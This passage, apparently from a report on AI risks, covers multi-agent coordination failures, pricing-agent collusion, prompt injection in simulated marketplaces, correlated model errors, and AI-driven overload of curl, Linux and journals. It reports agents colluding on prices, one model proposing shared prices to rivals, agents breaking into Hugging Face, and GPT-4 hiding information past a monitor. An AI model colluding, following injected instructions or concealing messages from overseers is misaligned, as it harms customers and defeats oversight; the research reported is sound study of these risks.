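Competitive pressure has still caused harm where those safeguards were weak. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) found that less profitable US airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure to match a new Airbus model, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A US congressional investigation later criticised Boeing's handling of the design and the regulator's oversight. Regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft, and the crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars.

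AI companies have similar reasons to prevent failures that their customers can see. A business will notice if an agent deletes its files, and can buy a more reliable one. In this respect, GPT-6.1 Astra was like an aircraft that failed its test flights. But much of the harm from AI may fall on people who never chose the product, or appear only after many companies have adopted it. Airlines also became safer by studying crashes, which killed hundreds of people but left others able to learn from them. Developers can learn from a break-in at Hugging Face in the same way, but a loss of control might not leave people able to do so.

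## What happens when many AI systems deal with one another?

A developer can test its own model thoroughly and still not know what will happen when the model deals with other companies' models. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents that are each safe on their own are not necessarily safe as a group, even when one organisation controls all of them. In a market or on a road, the agents belong to different owners, and perhaps nobody has tested them together.

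### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach one result when another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as sellers keeping prices high together.

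Agents that are competent on their own can still fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an ambulance, following American driving rules, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian ones. The two failed to clear a path together in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but a more capable one would have the same trouble if it didn't know which rule the other car followed. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents communicate better, except when there is no time to communicate.

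One example of conflict comes from a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which AI agents ran eight simulated countries. All five language models tested escalated in some way, even when the scenario started neutral and peaceful options were available. Critch describes an extreme version, a "flash war" that escalates too fast for people to stop.

AI agents have colluded on prices in a simulated business. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 report by Andon Labs on Vending-Bench, the company's test of how well AI agents run a vending machine business. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to the rival agents and later noted that its coordination had worked. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also cooperated when they weren't supposed to.

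### Markets where agents buy and sell

A market can also work badly because the agents in it make similar mistakes. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. If a customer wanted a particular dish from a restaurant with live music, their agent searched for restaurants, asked them about prices and facilities, and paid for the offer it chose.

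Bansal and colleagues measured each customer's gain as the value of the order minus its price, and gave the order no value if anything the customer wanted was missing. A customer who valued a meal at $40 and paid $18 would gain $22, but would lose $18 if they wanted live music and the restaurant had none.

Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when they received a list of the three best matches. With an ordinary search they did worse, but still better than a customer who bought the right dishes at the lowest price without checking the facilities. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to use minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

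The agents also tended to accept the first offer, choosing it 60 to 100 per cent of the time depending on the model and the market. They rarely chose the third. This does no harm if the later offers are no better. But if most customers' agents behave this way, a restaurant gains more by replying a second sooner than by cooking better food or lowering its prices. Agents that don't compare offers would also waste much of the benefit Duettmann hopes for from AI-assisted bargaining.

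Newer models were better in some respects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never fell for fake awards, invented reviews or instructions hidden in a restaurant's description. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open-weight models to send all their payments to the dishonest business. However, in some tests Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time.

Changing the market might help more than improving the model. The leading models showed little preference for businesses at the top of a list, so a marketplace could collect offers for a minute and then show them all at once, though Bansal and colleagues did not test this. The businesses in their study were invented, and none of the agents learned from earlier purchases. A real customer who kept getting the wrong meal could complain or switch to another agent.

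### Sharing a limited resource

Shared-resource games test whether agents can hold back when each would gain by taking more. *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses a version of one such game, GovSim, in which a lake holds up to 100 units of fish. In each of 12 rounds, every agent secretly decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 units. If fewer than 5 units are left, the stock collapses. *Theory of Scene* tells each agent to maximise its own long-run catch.

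Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 units of fish, and the remaining stock doubles after each round up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 units from the full lake, 50 remain and double to 100, so the agents can repeat this every round and catch 600 units over 12 rounds. If each takes 15, only 25 remain, and these double to 50. The agents want 75 in the next round, so they catch all 50 and the fishing ends after a total catch of 125. If only one agent takes 15 in the first round while the others take 10, the stock still recovers to 90, so the first step towards collapse looks harmless.

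In the original 2024 GovSim study, Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on a fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. Hammond and colleagues report that even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54 per cent of cases. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), most failures occurred because the models could not work out the long-term consequences of what they took.

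*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews several later experiments and finds that models with better reasoning are not always more cooperative, so weak reasoning doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Some capable models failed to coordinate even when they had nothing to lose by doing so. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, where players choose how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. Free-riders pay little or nothing and still share in the benefits. A model that reasons well may predict that the fish will run out, but also that its own restraint won't save them if the others keep fishing.

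Models also differ in how much they cooperate. In a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, which Hammond and colleagues describe, successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70 per cent and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60 per cent. These models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to their successors, but even then, testing one company's agents would have been a poor way to predict how the others behaved.

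People don't manage shared resources perfectly either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* notes that cooperation in experiments with people usually starts high and declines over repeated rounds, and that researchers have used punishments and rewards to sustain it. *Theory of Scene* removed the stage of GovSim in which agents see what everyone has caught and negotiate before the next round. Its version is therefore harder than what most villages sharing a lake would face, and it is a poor model of agents that can talk to one another and enforce a quota.

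### Prices that stay high

Researchers were studying pricing software long before language models. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work from 2016 showing that many sellers on Amazon already used programs to set prices automatically. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs that learn by trial and error could keep prices above the competitive level in a simulated market. Fish and colleagues later ran similar experiments with language models to see whether they would keep prices high without instructions to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues described these experiments as the first of their kind.

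Evidence also comes from real sales. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that adapts to competitors' prices. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins rose by 9 per cent at stations that had competitors, and by 28 per cent where only two stations competed. A margin is only part of the price, so if a station made 10 cents a litre before, a 28 per cent rise would cost drivers an extra 2.8 cents a litre.

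In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, in a market where two sellers offer the same product and every customer buys from the cheaper one. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the price should fall almost to cost. Most older learning programs did reach a price near cost, though some needed millions of rounds.

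With language models, the result depended on how the sellers used them. The table shows the share of the total gains from trade that went to customers.

| How the sellers set prices | Customers' share |
|---|---:|
| Both language models set a price every round and see all recent prices, including the rival's | 15% |
| Both language models revise their pricing plan every 25 or 50 rounds and see only a summary of their own results | 95% |
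| One language model of the second kind competes with an older learning program | 72–84% |

The models' written notes suggest how prices stayed high in the first case. A model sometimes rejected a price cut that would have brought in more money immediately, because it predicted that its rival would later cut prices in response. Bichler and colleagues treat these notes with caution, since a model's explanation may not match what produced its decision.

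They then changed one feature at a time in a market where the two products differed slightly. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full price history with a summary, removed about half of the price increase. But hiding prices doesn't always work. In one run with two differently designed agents, the agent that couldn't see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices still worked, and both prices stayed well above the competitive level.

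When the same two agents could see each other's prices, one held its price at the maximum while the other usually matched it and occasionally went slightly lower. Together they earned 98 per cent of what a monopolist would have, and the agent that undercut took two thirds of that total. This was also a single run, so it shows what can happen but not how often. GPT-5.6 Terra also kept prices high, with or without its reasoning mode.

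More sellers might make high prices harder to sustain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested a smaller DeepSeek model ten times for each number of sellers. Two sellers took 195 rounds on average to reach lasting collusion, three took 208 and four took 542. Five sellers never reached it within 1,000 rounds. But in one run by Bichler and colleagues, four Gemini agents all charged the maximum price from round 74 on. The models and set-ups differed, so a regulator couldn't assume that four or five sellers are enough to keep prices down.

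Sellers may adopt such agents even if they don't want to collude. Against four older learning programs, the language model that saw only summaries earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit, mainly by undercutting rivals that adapted more slowly. Once every seller has a language model, that advantage disappears, and prices could end up near cost or near the monopoly level, depending on how sellers set up their agents.

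Competition authorities may struggle to prove that anyone broke the law, since a high price can emerge without an agreement or any message between the sellers. Where agents do exchange messages, someone reading them may miss hidden information. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-4 hid information in ordinary-looking text and got it past an equally capable monitor 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the older GPT-3.5.

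### When agents share a weakness

Organisations often have several agents check the same work, expecting one to catch what another misses. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If they do so independently, the chance that all three miss the same error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so one error in 1,000 gets through. If the checkers are copies of one model and all miss the same errors, the second and third add to the cost without catching anything new, and 100 errors in 1,000 get through.

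Most groups of models probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each checker misses 10 per cent of errors. Half of those are errors that fool every checker, and it misses the rest independently. About 50 errors in 1,000 then get past all three checkers, and adding more of the same kind can't bring that number below 50. Agreement among the checkers is weak evidence that the work is correct, because they would also agree about those 50 errors.

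Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If each question had three wrong answers, two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Some of the overlap may come from questions with one tempting wrong answer, which might mislead people as well. But the overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, and it persisted across companies and designs. A hospital that uses a second model from a different supplier to check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects. Gradient Institute recommends adding checks that work differently, such as human review or fixed rules.

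Agents can also make one another's errors worse. One cause is what Reid and colleagues call "conformity bias", agents' tendency to go along with each other when they should be judging independently. Errors can also build up without any discussion. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. A newer model might lose less each time, but a reader who sees only the last version can't tell how much has been lost.

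Sharing a model also has advantages. In the driving experiment, the cars failed far more often when training had given them different rules. If all the cars in a city ran the same model, there might be fewer misunderstandings at junctions, but one fault could affect every car on the same day.

### The flash crash of 2010

Programs much simpler than today's AI can produce a bad result by reacting to one another. Hammond and colleagues mention two pricing programs that drove the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to about $24 million in 2011. Suppose one program always charges 30 per cent more than its rival, and the rival always charges 1 per cent less than the first. Each round then raises both prices by about 29 per cent, and a $50 book costs over $1 million after 40 rounds. Each rule might make sense against a competitor with a fixed price.

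The best-documented case with serious consequences is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed it in a joint report. Share prices were already falling that day when an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, regardless of price.

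High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program sold more as trading volume rose, as if higher volume meant that the market could absorb more. For example, it would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 changed hands. If traders passed the same contracts back and forth until the total reached 50,000, it would sell 4,500, even though no new buyers had arrived.

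The Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, at its lowest point, and it recovered much of the loss within half an hour. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. People still disagree about how much each cause contributed. US prosecutors later accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of helping to cause the crash by placing large orders he intended to cancel. If they were right, deliberate manipulation made the programs' reactions to one another more damaging.

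The fall in the futures market ended after a circuit breaker stopped trading for five seconds. A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast. Five seconds is too short for most people to make a decision, but the pause interrupted the cycle in which each program reacted to the others' latest trades, and it gave new buyers' orders time to arrive. Longer pauses also let people check whether any news explains the fall, and switch off a faulty program. Under the rules that US exchanges adopted after the crash, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 normally stops the whole market for 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall closes it for the day. Separate rules pause trading in individual shares.

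A badly designed circuit breaker can add to a panic. China introduced one in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after investors apparently hurried to sell before it halted trading.

Circuit breakers would be harder to apply to AI agents in general. A stock exchange can halt all trading because every trade passes through its computers, whereas agents that deal by email or through many websites can't all be stopped from one place. An online marketplace could pause the agents on its site, and a cloud company could pause those on its machines, but each would need to know what abnormal behaviour looks like. Investors can also wait 15 minutes without much harm, while a hospital whose agents order its blood supplies might need people ready to take over as soon as the agents were paused.

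### From experiments to real markets

The experiments show that agents that are acceptable individually can produce bad results together, and simpler programs have already done so outside the laboratory, at German petrol stations and in the flash crash. The experiments do not measure how often real deployments fail. Most of the pricing experiments lasted a few hundred or a few thousand rounds, with no new competitors and no managers to overrule the agents. Real markets have both of these protections, but they also have attackers, sudden changes in demand and agents that nobody designed to work together.

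The same kind of model left customers with 15 per cent of the gains in one set-up and 95 per cent in another, so testing the underlying model alone is not enough. Bichler and colleagues argue that auditors need to test the whole system a company uses, including its instructions, its memory, what it can see of its rivals and how often it changes its prices. Auditors would also need to test it against different opponents. Average prices could show that customers are paying too much, but only a record of individual transactions would show whether sellers hold prices steady together or take turns undercutting one another.

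Regulators would also need to know how often AI agents deal with each other. Hammond and colleagues want researchers to monitor how many interactions are between people, between people and AI, and between AI systems. They also want researchers to track which systems have so many others depending on them that a failure would spread. If one deal in 1,000 between agents goes badly wrong, a market with 10,000 such deals a day would have ten failures a day, and a market with ten million would have 10,000. If the agents share a model, the failures might also happen at the same time, so regulators would need to know which model each service uses.

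Comparisons with people are also scarce. Petrol station owners sometimes kept prices high before they had pricing software, and fishing communities have exhausted their own waters. To find out how much AI agents add to these problems, researchers could give people and agents the same market, information and number of rounds. They could then repeat the test with people supervising the agents, which is how many companies are likely to use them at first.

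## Are institutions and labour markets keeping up?

Supervising AI takes people's time, and some institutions have already run short of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that change could happen faster than institutions can adapt. This is easiest to check where someone counted submissions before and after AI made them easy to produce. The best records come from software security, where small teams check reports that anyone can send.

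### Security reports at curl

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion copies in phones, cars and televisions. In 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which eventually paid people over $100,000 for reporting 87 confirmed security flaws.

For years, more than 15 per cent of the reports of flaws in curl were real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model. About two reports arrived each week, and each occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. Some of those people had only three hours a week for curl. If three people spend an hour each on every report, finding one real flaw takes 20 hours of work when 15 per cent of reports are genuine,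 and 60 hours when 5 per cent are.

Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Fewer arrived in February, but Stenberg wrote in a weekly summary that month that it was too early to draw conclusions. Curl had also moved its reporting to another website, which may have contributed to the fall. Curl's experience in 2025 was also unusual. Comparable projects such as Ruby and Node saw little or no increase in reports, according to figures Stenberg received from HackerOne, the company that hosted the bounty.

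In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost everyone now used AI to write their reports. Reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, and the share that identified real vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16 per cent. By May the team was receiving more than one report a day.

Better reports gave the team more work. With two reports a week, 5 per cent of them valid, the team would confirm a vulnerability about every ten weeks. With seven a week, 15 per cent of them valid, it would confirm about one a week. For each, the team must repair the flaw, find out when it first appeared and publish a notice. Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who were guessing, but it couldn't reduce the number of real flaws that better tools were finding.

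In June, Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the curl project would accept no vulnerability reports in July, except from customers with support contracts. The maintainers recovered and caught up on other work. Stenberg recorded no emergency during the month, but could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. No company bought a support contract out of worry, which he took as a sign that commercial users weren't alarmed. It may also mean that companies expect volunteers to keep their software secure without pay.

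The team could still act quickly. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported a serious flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. That release fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

Since 26 October, curl has handled all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public so outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg acknowledged that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. He described the change as a survival measure and did not expect the flood to ease for several months.

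In November a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the reports were useful. Three others were not problems, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The project had also started to tighten its criteria for calling something a vulnerability, which makes the five hard to compare with earlier figures.

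### The strain on Linux

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, has far more maintainers than curl, but they have run into the same problem. Its private security mailing list used to receive two or three reports a week. By March 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. Most of the reports were sound, but many were duplicates, because researchers were running the same tools on the same code.

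People who find a security flaw usually keep it secret until a fix is ready. That makes less sense if several others using AI are about to find it too, since attackers can use the same tools. Secrecy also prevents researchers from seeing that someone else has already reported the flaw. On 6 May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, proposed treating every security bug found with AI as public. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, quoted the proposal in his reply. The rule was in force within two weeks. The kernel documentation's *security bugs* page says that such bugs often reach the team from several researchers on the same day, and asks researchers not to publish a working demonstration.

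The pressure then moved to the people who install repairs. In July the Linux kernel team added 432 entries to the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities in two days. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that Jan Schaumann, a security specialist at Akamai, thought it was becoming impractical to review each one. An organisation could instead update all its machines every week, but large ones often have to test updates at length or have contracts that restrict changes. The hospital that needs six months to install repairs would be in this position, and its delay becomes more dangerous as the list of known flaws grows.

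Hurried repairs can also introduce new flaws. *Flooded Zones Part 2* (2026) describes a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, whose repair accidentally created another, Fragnesia. AI does not seem to have found either flaw, so the example shows only what can happen when maintainers rush.

By September the number of vulnerabilities fixed in each kernel release had risen from about 500 to more than 1,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* (2026). Most of these flaws were already there and nobody had looked for them, so the rise doesn't mean the kernel has become three times less safe. One maintainer estimated that a third to a half of the 648 changes his team had handled were low-priority fixes and tidying prompted by AI. Maintainers began to delete old drivers that hardly anyone used, because every bug in them still needed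 attention.

They also gained access to several frontier models to review changes and filter out imaginary bugs. In November Torvalds suggested that the worst might be over (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked*, 2026). In BPF, one part of the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*). If that spreads, senders will do some of the work they used to leave to maintainers, though somebody will still have to check the fixes. The team was still adjusting its rules in December, when *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) reported another rewrite.

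Other bug bounty programmes had a worse year. Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for other firms, said the number of reports it received more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also stopped paying researchers, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug hunters have ruined Linux security mailing list*.

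### Scientific papers and peer review

Journals rely on unpaid reviewers, whose number does not grow when papers become easier to write. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) describes a study by Gartenberg and colleagues of submissions to the journal *Organization Science*. Submissions rose by 42 per cent after the release of ChatGPT, while the number written with little or no AI fell. By February 2026 most authors were using AI for at least some of the writing.

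Gartenberg and colleagues found that heavier use of AI was associated with longer words, more jargon and lower readability scores, although many people expect AI to make papers clearer, especially when the authors are writing in a second language. Those scores measure style, not the quality of the research. Some of the extra papers may report good work that would otherwise have taken longer to appear.

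Reviewers also use AI. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined the papers and reviews for ICLR, a large AI conference. It classified 21 per cent of the reviews as entirely AI-generated and found some use of AI in more than half. Pangram has an interest in finding a problem, and its software can make mistakes. But if the figures are roughly right, some authors are receiving a machine's opinion instead of an expert's, and the conference's organisers may think they have more reviewing capacity than they do.

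arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, has always depended on volunteers to screen them. Its co-founder Paul Ginsparg says that they often can't recognise worthless AI papers by skimming them. In 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. In May 2026 the section's chair announced that authors who left clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as references to papers that don't exist, would be banned for a year. After that, they would have to get each paper accepted by a reputable journal or conference before posting it.

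Other bodies limit the number of submissions directly. Since September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, after one researcher submitted more than 40 in a single round. The organisers of the 2026 IJCAI conference on AI introduced a $100 fee for papers whose authors had also submitted others, and promised to spend the money on supporting reviewers. Most researchers submit too few applications or papers to be affected by either rule.

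### Courts, consultations and job applications

Courts and local councils have published fewer comparable figures. The delayed wind farms in Estonia and the growing caseload in Brazil show that AI can add to their work, but not how often it does. Caseloads also rise for other reasons, such as a recession or a new law, so comparing the number of cases before and after ChatGPT's release would not be enough to measure AI's effect.

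The damage is clearer when somebody submits false material. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Courts have this power over lawyers because they sign each document and have a licence to lose. The threat of punishment is weaker against people who represent themselves, but they also gain the most from cheap legal help. A tenant who could not afford a lawyer may now be able to answer an eviction notice properly, though this also adds to the court's workload.

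Employers are receiving more job applications and learning less from each. The *New York Times* reported in June 2025 that people were submitting about 11,000 applications a minute through LinkedIn, 45 per cent more than a year earlier. Automated tools contributed to the rise, although a weak job market also makes people apply more often. Galdin and Silbert found that written applications on Freelancer.com had become less informative, but the loss of accuracy in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments was modest. Applications therefore still predict quality to some extent.

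### Telling participation from noise

An institution can't tell from a rise in submissions alone whether it is under attack or hearing from people it used to miss. Curl received too many reports in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the problem was mostly worthless reports, and the remedy was to make them less rewarding to submit. In 2026 much of the increase came from useful reports, and a rule that turned them away would have left real flaws in billions of devices.

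The share of submissions that prove valid is a better guide, but it can mislead when the total changes. Suppose a council receives 100 objections to a plan, and 30 raise a point that officials hadn't considered. With AI it receives 400, of which 60 raise a new point. The useful share has halved, from 30 to 15 per cent, but that doesn't prove abuse, and officials get twice as many new points if they have time to read everything. The council could decide that the extra 30 points are worth the extra reading, or ask for shorter submissions.

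Many of the 60 objections might also make the same point. A second report of the same flaw is of little use to a security team, but repeated objections may show a council that more residents care about the problem, unless one person used AI to write them all. Public bodies therefore have more reason than software projects to find out whether different people sent the messages.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

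The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms about their use of AI. Until late 2025 it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and by then about one in ten said they did. It then asked about AI in any business function, which also includes work such as marketing and accounting. The share jumped mainly because the question was broader, so a chart that joins the two series would show a sudden rush to adopt AI that did not happen.

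*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that, on the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, or half a percentage point a month. At that rate, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years. This is quick for a new technology but leaves time to adjust, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of slow adoption better than the idea of a century of change in a decade.

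The survey counts a firm where one person drafts advertisements with a chatbot the same as one that has automated all its customer service. It also gives a small shop the same weight as a large employer when it reports the share of firms using AI. Firms could therefore use AI much more while the reported share barely changed. A flood of submissions can also occur without firms adopting AI, since a few thousand individuals were enough to overwhelm the maintainers of curl and Linux.

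### Young workers and everyone else

The most discussed evidence on jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an analysis of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, was 19 per cent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

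The first version of the study, from 2025, compared workers within the same firms. A company in trouble would probably cut many kinds of job, so its problems should not create a gap between exposed and unexposed ones. In those data, employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. But causes other than AI could still have affected mainly junior staff in the same occupations. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. A company that had hired too many programmers might stop recruiting graduates first, even without AI.

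In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys on chatbot use in 11 Danish occupations exposed to AI to official records, and found no significant change in earnings or working hours. Their data ended in 2024, before AI agents became common, so they can't rule out later effects.

The Danish and American results could both be right. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, and each year ten leave and ten young people replace them. If it hires eight instead, its workforce shrinks by only 2 per cent in the first year and nobody loses a job, but a fifth of the openings for young people disappear. Average wages and hours would hardly change. The same would be true of the law firms that stopped taking trainees, and the shortage of experienced staff would appear years later.

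Governments are slower to respond to the loss of entry-level jobs than to a factory closure. Unemployment benefits usually go to people who have lost a job, so a graduate who never got one may not qualify. Employers benefit from experienced staff, but each has little reason to train them because a rival can hire them away. The labour market as a whole seems to be coping, but the entry-level jobs that are the main way into some professions may be getting scarcer. The evidence isn't yet good enough to say how much of any such decline is due to AI.

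### More code than software

Workers can produce more without their organisations delivering much more. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that measured this among software developers. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

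Such a gap can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. If writing code takes 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes about 77 per cent of the original time, so the same team can release about 30 per cent more. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could release only about 56 per cent more than it did originally, unless it also sped up design, testing and review.

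Two projects have recently used AI to rewrite curl in another programming language. One claimed to have done it for $8,600. In the roughly three weeks its agents worked on the rewrite, curl's own developers made over 200 fixes that the copy lacked. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that writing the code once had never been the hard part. He has an obvious interest in defending the original, but users do need someone to keep maintaining the code.

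The gap supports the view that organisations slow AI's effects, but it could shrink quickly if AI takes over testing and review, as the kernel maintainers are beginning to let it do. *Flooded Zones Part 2* claimed in May that language models did not help with any step after a report reached the maintainers, but by September that was no longer true of Linux.

### What each response costs

Institutions have tried five main responses to overload, and each puts the cost on someone different.

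| Response | Example | Cost to the institution | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the door or stop paying | curl's July pause and the end of its bounty | Valid reports wait or never come | Skilled researchers who relied on rewards |
| Charge or cap | Conference fees, limits on grant applications | Payments, refunds and disputes | People with little money or many good ideas |
| Check or ban senders | arXiv's one-year ban | Investigations and appeals | Newcomers and people who need anonymity |
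| Sort with AI | Reviews of kernel changes | Access to models, and people to check them | Senders of unusual but valid work |
| Work in public | curl and Linux | Attackers learn of flaws sooner | Users who install repairs late |

Many of Stenberg's readers urged him to charge a refundable fee for each report. Suppose the fee is $25 and a genuine flaw earns $500. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of being right would still gain slightly on average, because their expected reward is $25 and they lose the fee only 95 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent, they would lose about $20 on average. The fee would therefore stop the wildest guesses but leave many poor reports. Stenberg refused because handling payments from many countries is a burden, and because some people with real findings could not or would not pay. Removing the reward discouraged guessing without the work of handling payments.

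Checking senders works only if a bad reputation follows them. HackerOne lowers the score of people whose reports fail, but they can open a new account the next week. Requiring proof of identity would prevent this, although *Flooded Zones Part 2* points out that any measure that makes it harder to pose as a fake person also makes things somewhat harder for real people. A whistleblower who has to prove their identity, for example, may decide not to write at all.

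AI sorting saves the most time but loses some genuine reports. If 150 of 1,000 reports are genuine, a filter that rejects 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the genuine ones leaves only 220 to read, but it also rejects 15 that describe real flaws. An institution would never learn about these unless people regularly checked a sample of the rejected reports.

### Which institutions have adapted

Stenberg dates the decline of curl's bounty programme to the second half of 2024, and curl ended the programme more than a year after the decline began. It responded to the wave of better reports by announcing a pause within about four months and changing its whole procedure within eight. Linux changed its rule on secrecy within weeks of Torvalds proposing it. Both are small communities that can rewrite their own rules without asking anyone. arXiv's ban came three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.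 The official in Riga who wants to use AI to answer AI-written letters is still waiting for the law to allow it.

These institutions adapted partly by overworking the people who run them. Stenberg wrote in May that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours, and in October that all the key maintainers felt overloaded. A project can appear to cope until a maintainer leaves. The number of experienced reviewers grows much more slowly than the number of submissions, so MacAskill and Moorhouse are partly right even here, where rules are easy to change.

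An institution would be failing to adapt if valid submissions waited longer every quarter, even after it had changed its rules. For software, the most useful figures would be the time between a valid report of a flaw and an installed repair, and the share of flaws that attackers exploit during that time. Journals could publish how long authors wait and how often reviewers miss errors that editors have planted in a test paper. Courts, councils and employers could report how many first-time applicants succeed, because otherwise a filter that protects staff by turning newcomers away would look like a success.

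To test whether the labour market is adjusting, researchers could follow the people who were 22 to 25 when the gap opened. If these workers find equally good work by their late twenties, the market has adjusted, though slowly. If they stay behind, or if the gap spreads to workers in their thirties, retraining and benefits are arriving too late or reaching the wrong people. Payroll records can show this within months, while a shortage of experienced professionals would take a decade to become visible.

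## Can rivals agree to slow down or set common rules?

If developers agreed to improve AI more slowly, journals, courts and employers would have more time to adjust. In the payoff table for developers A and B, a promise of caution changes nothing if they choose only once. Real developers compete month after month, so one that breaks an agreement now may lose its rival's cooperation later. Whether that risk deters cheating depends largely on how soon the rival would find out.

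### How soon rivals must discover cheating

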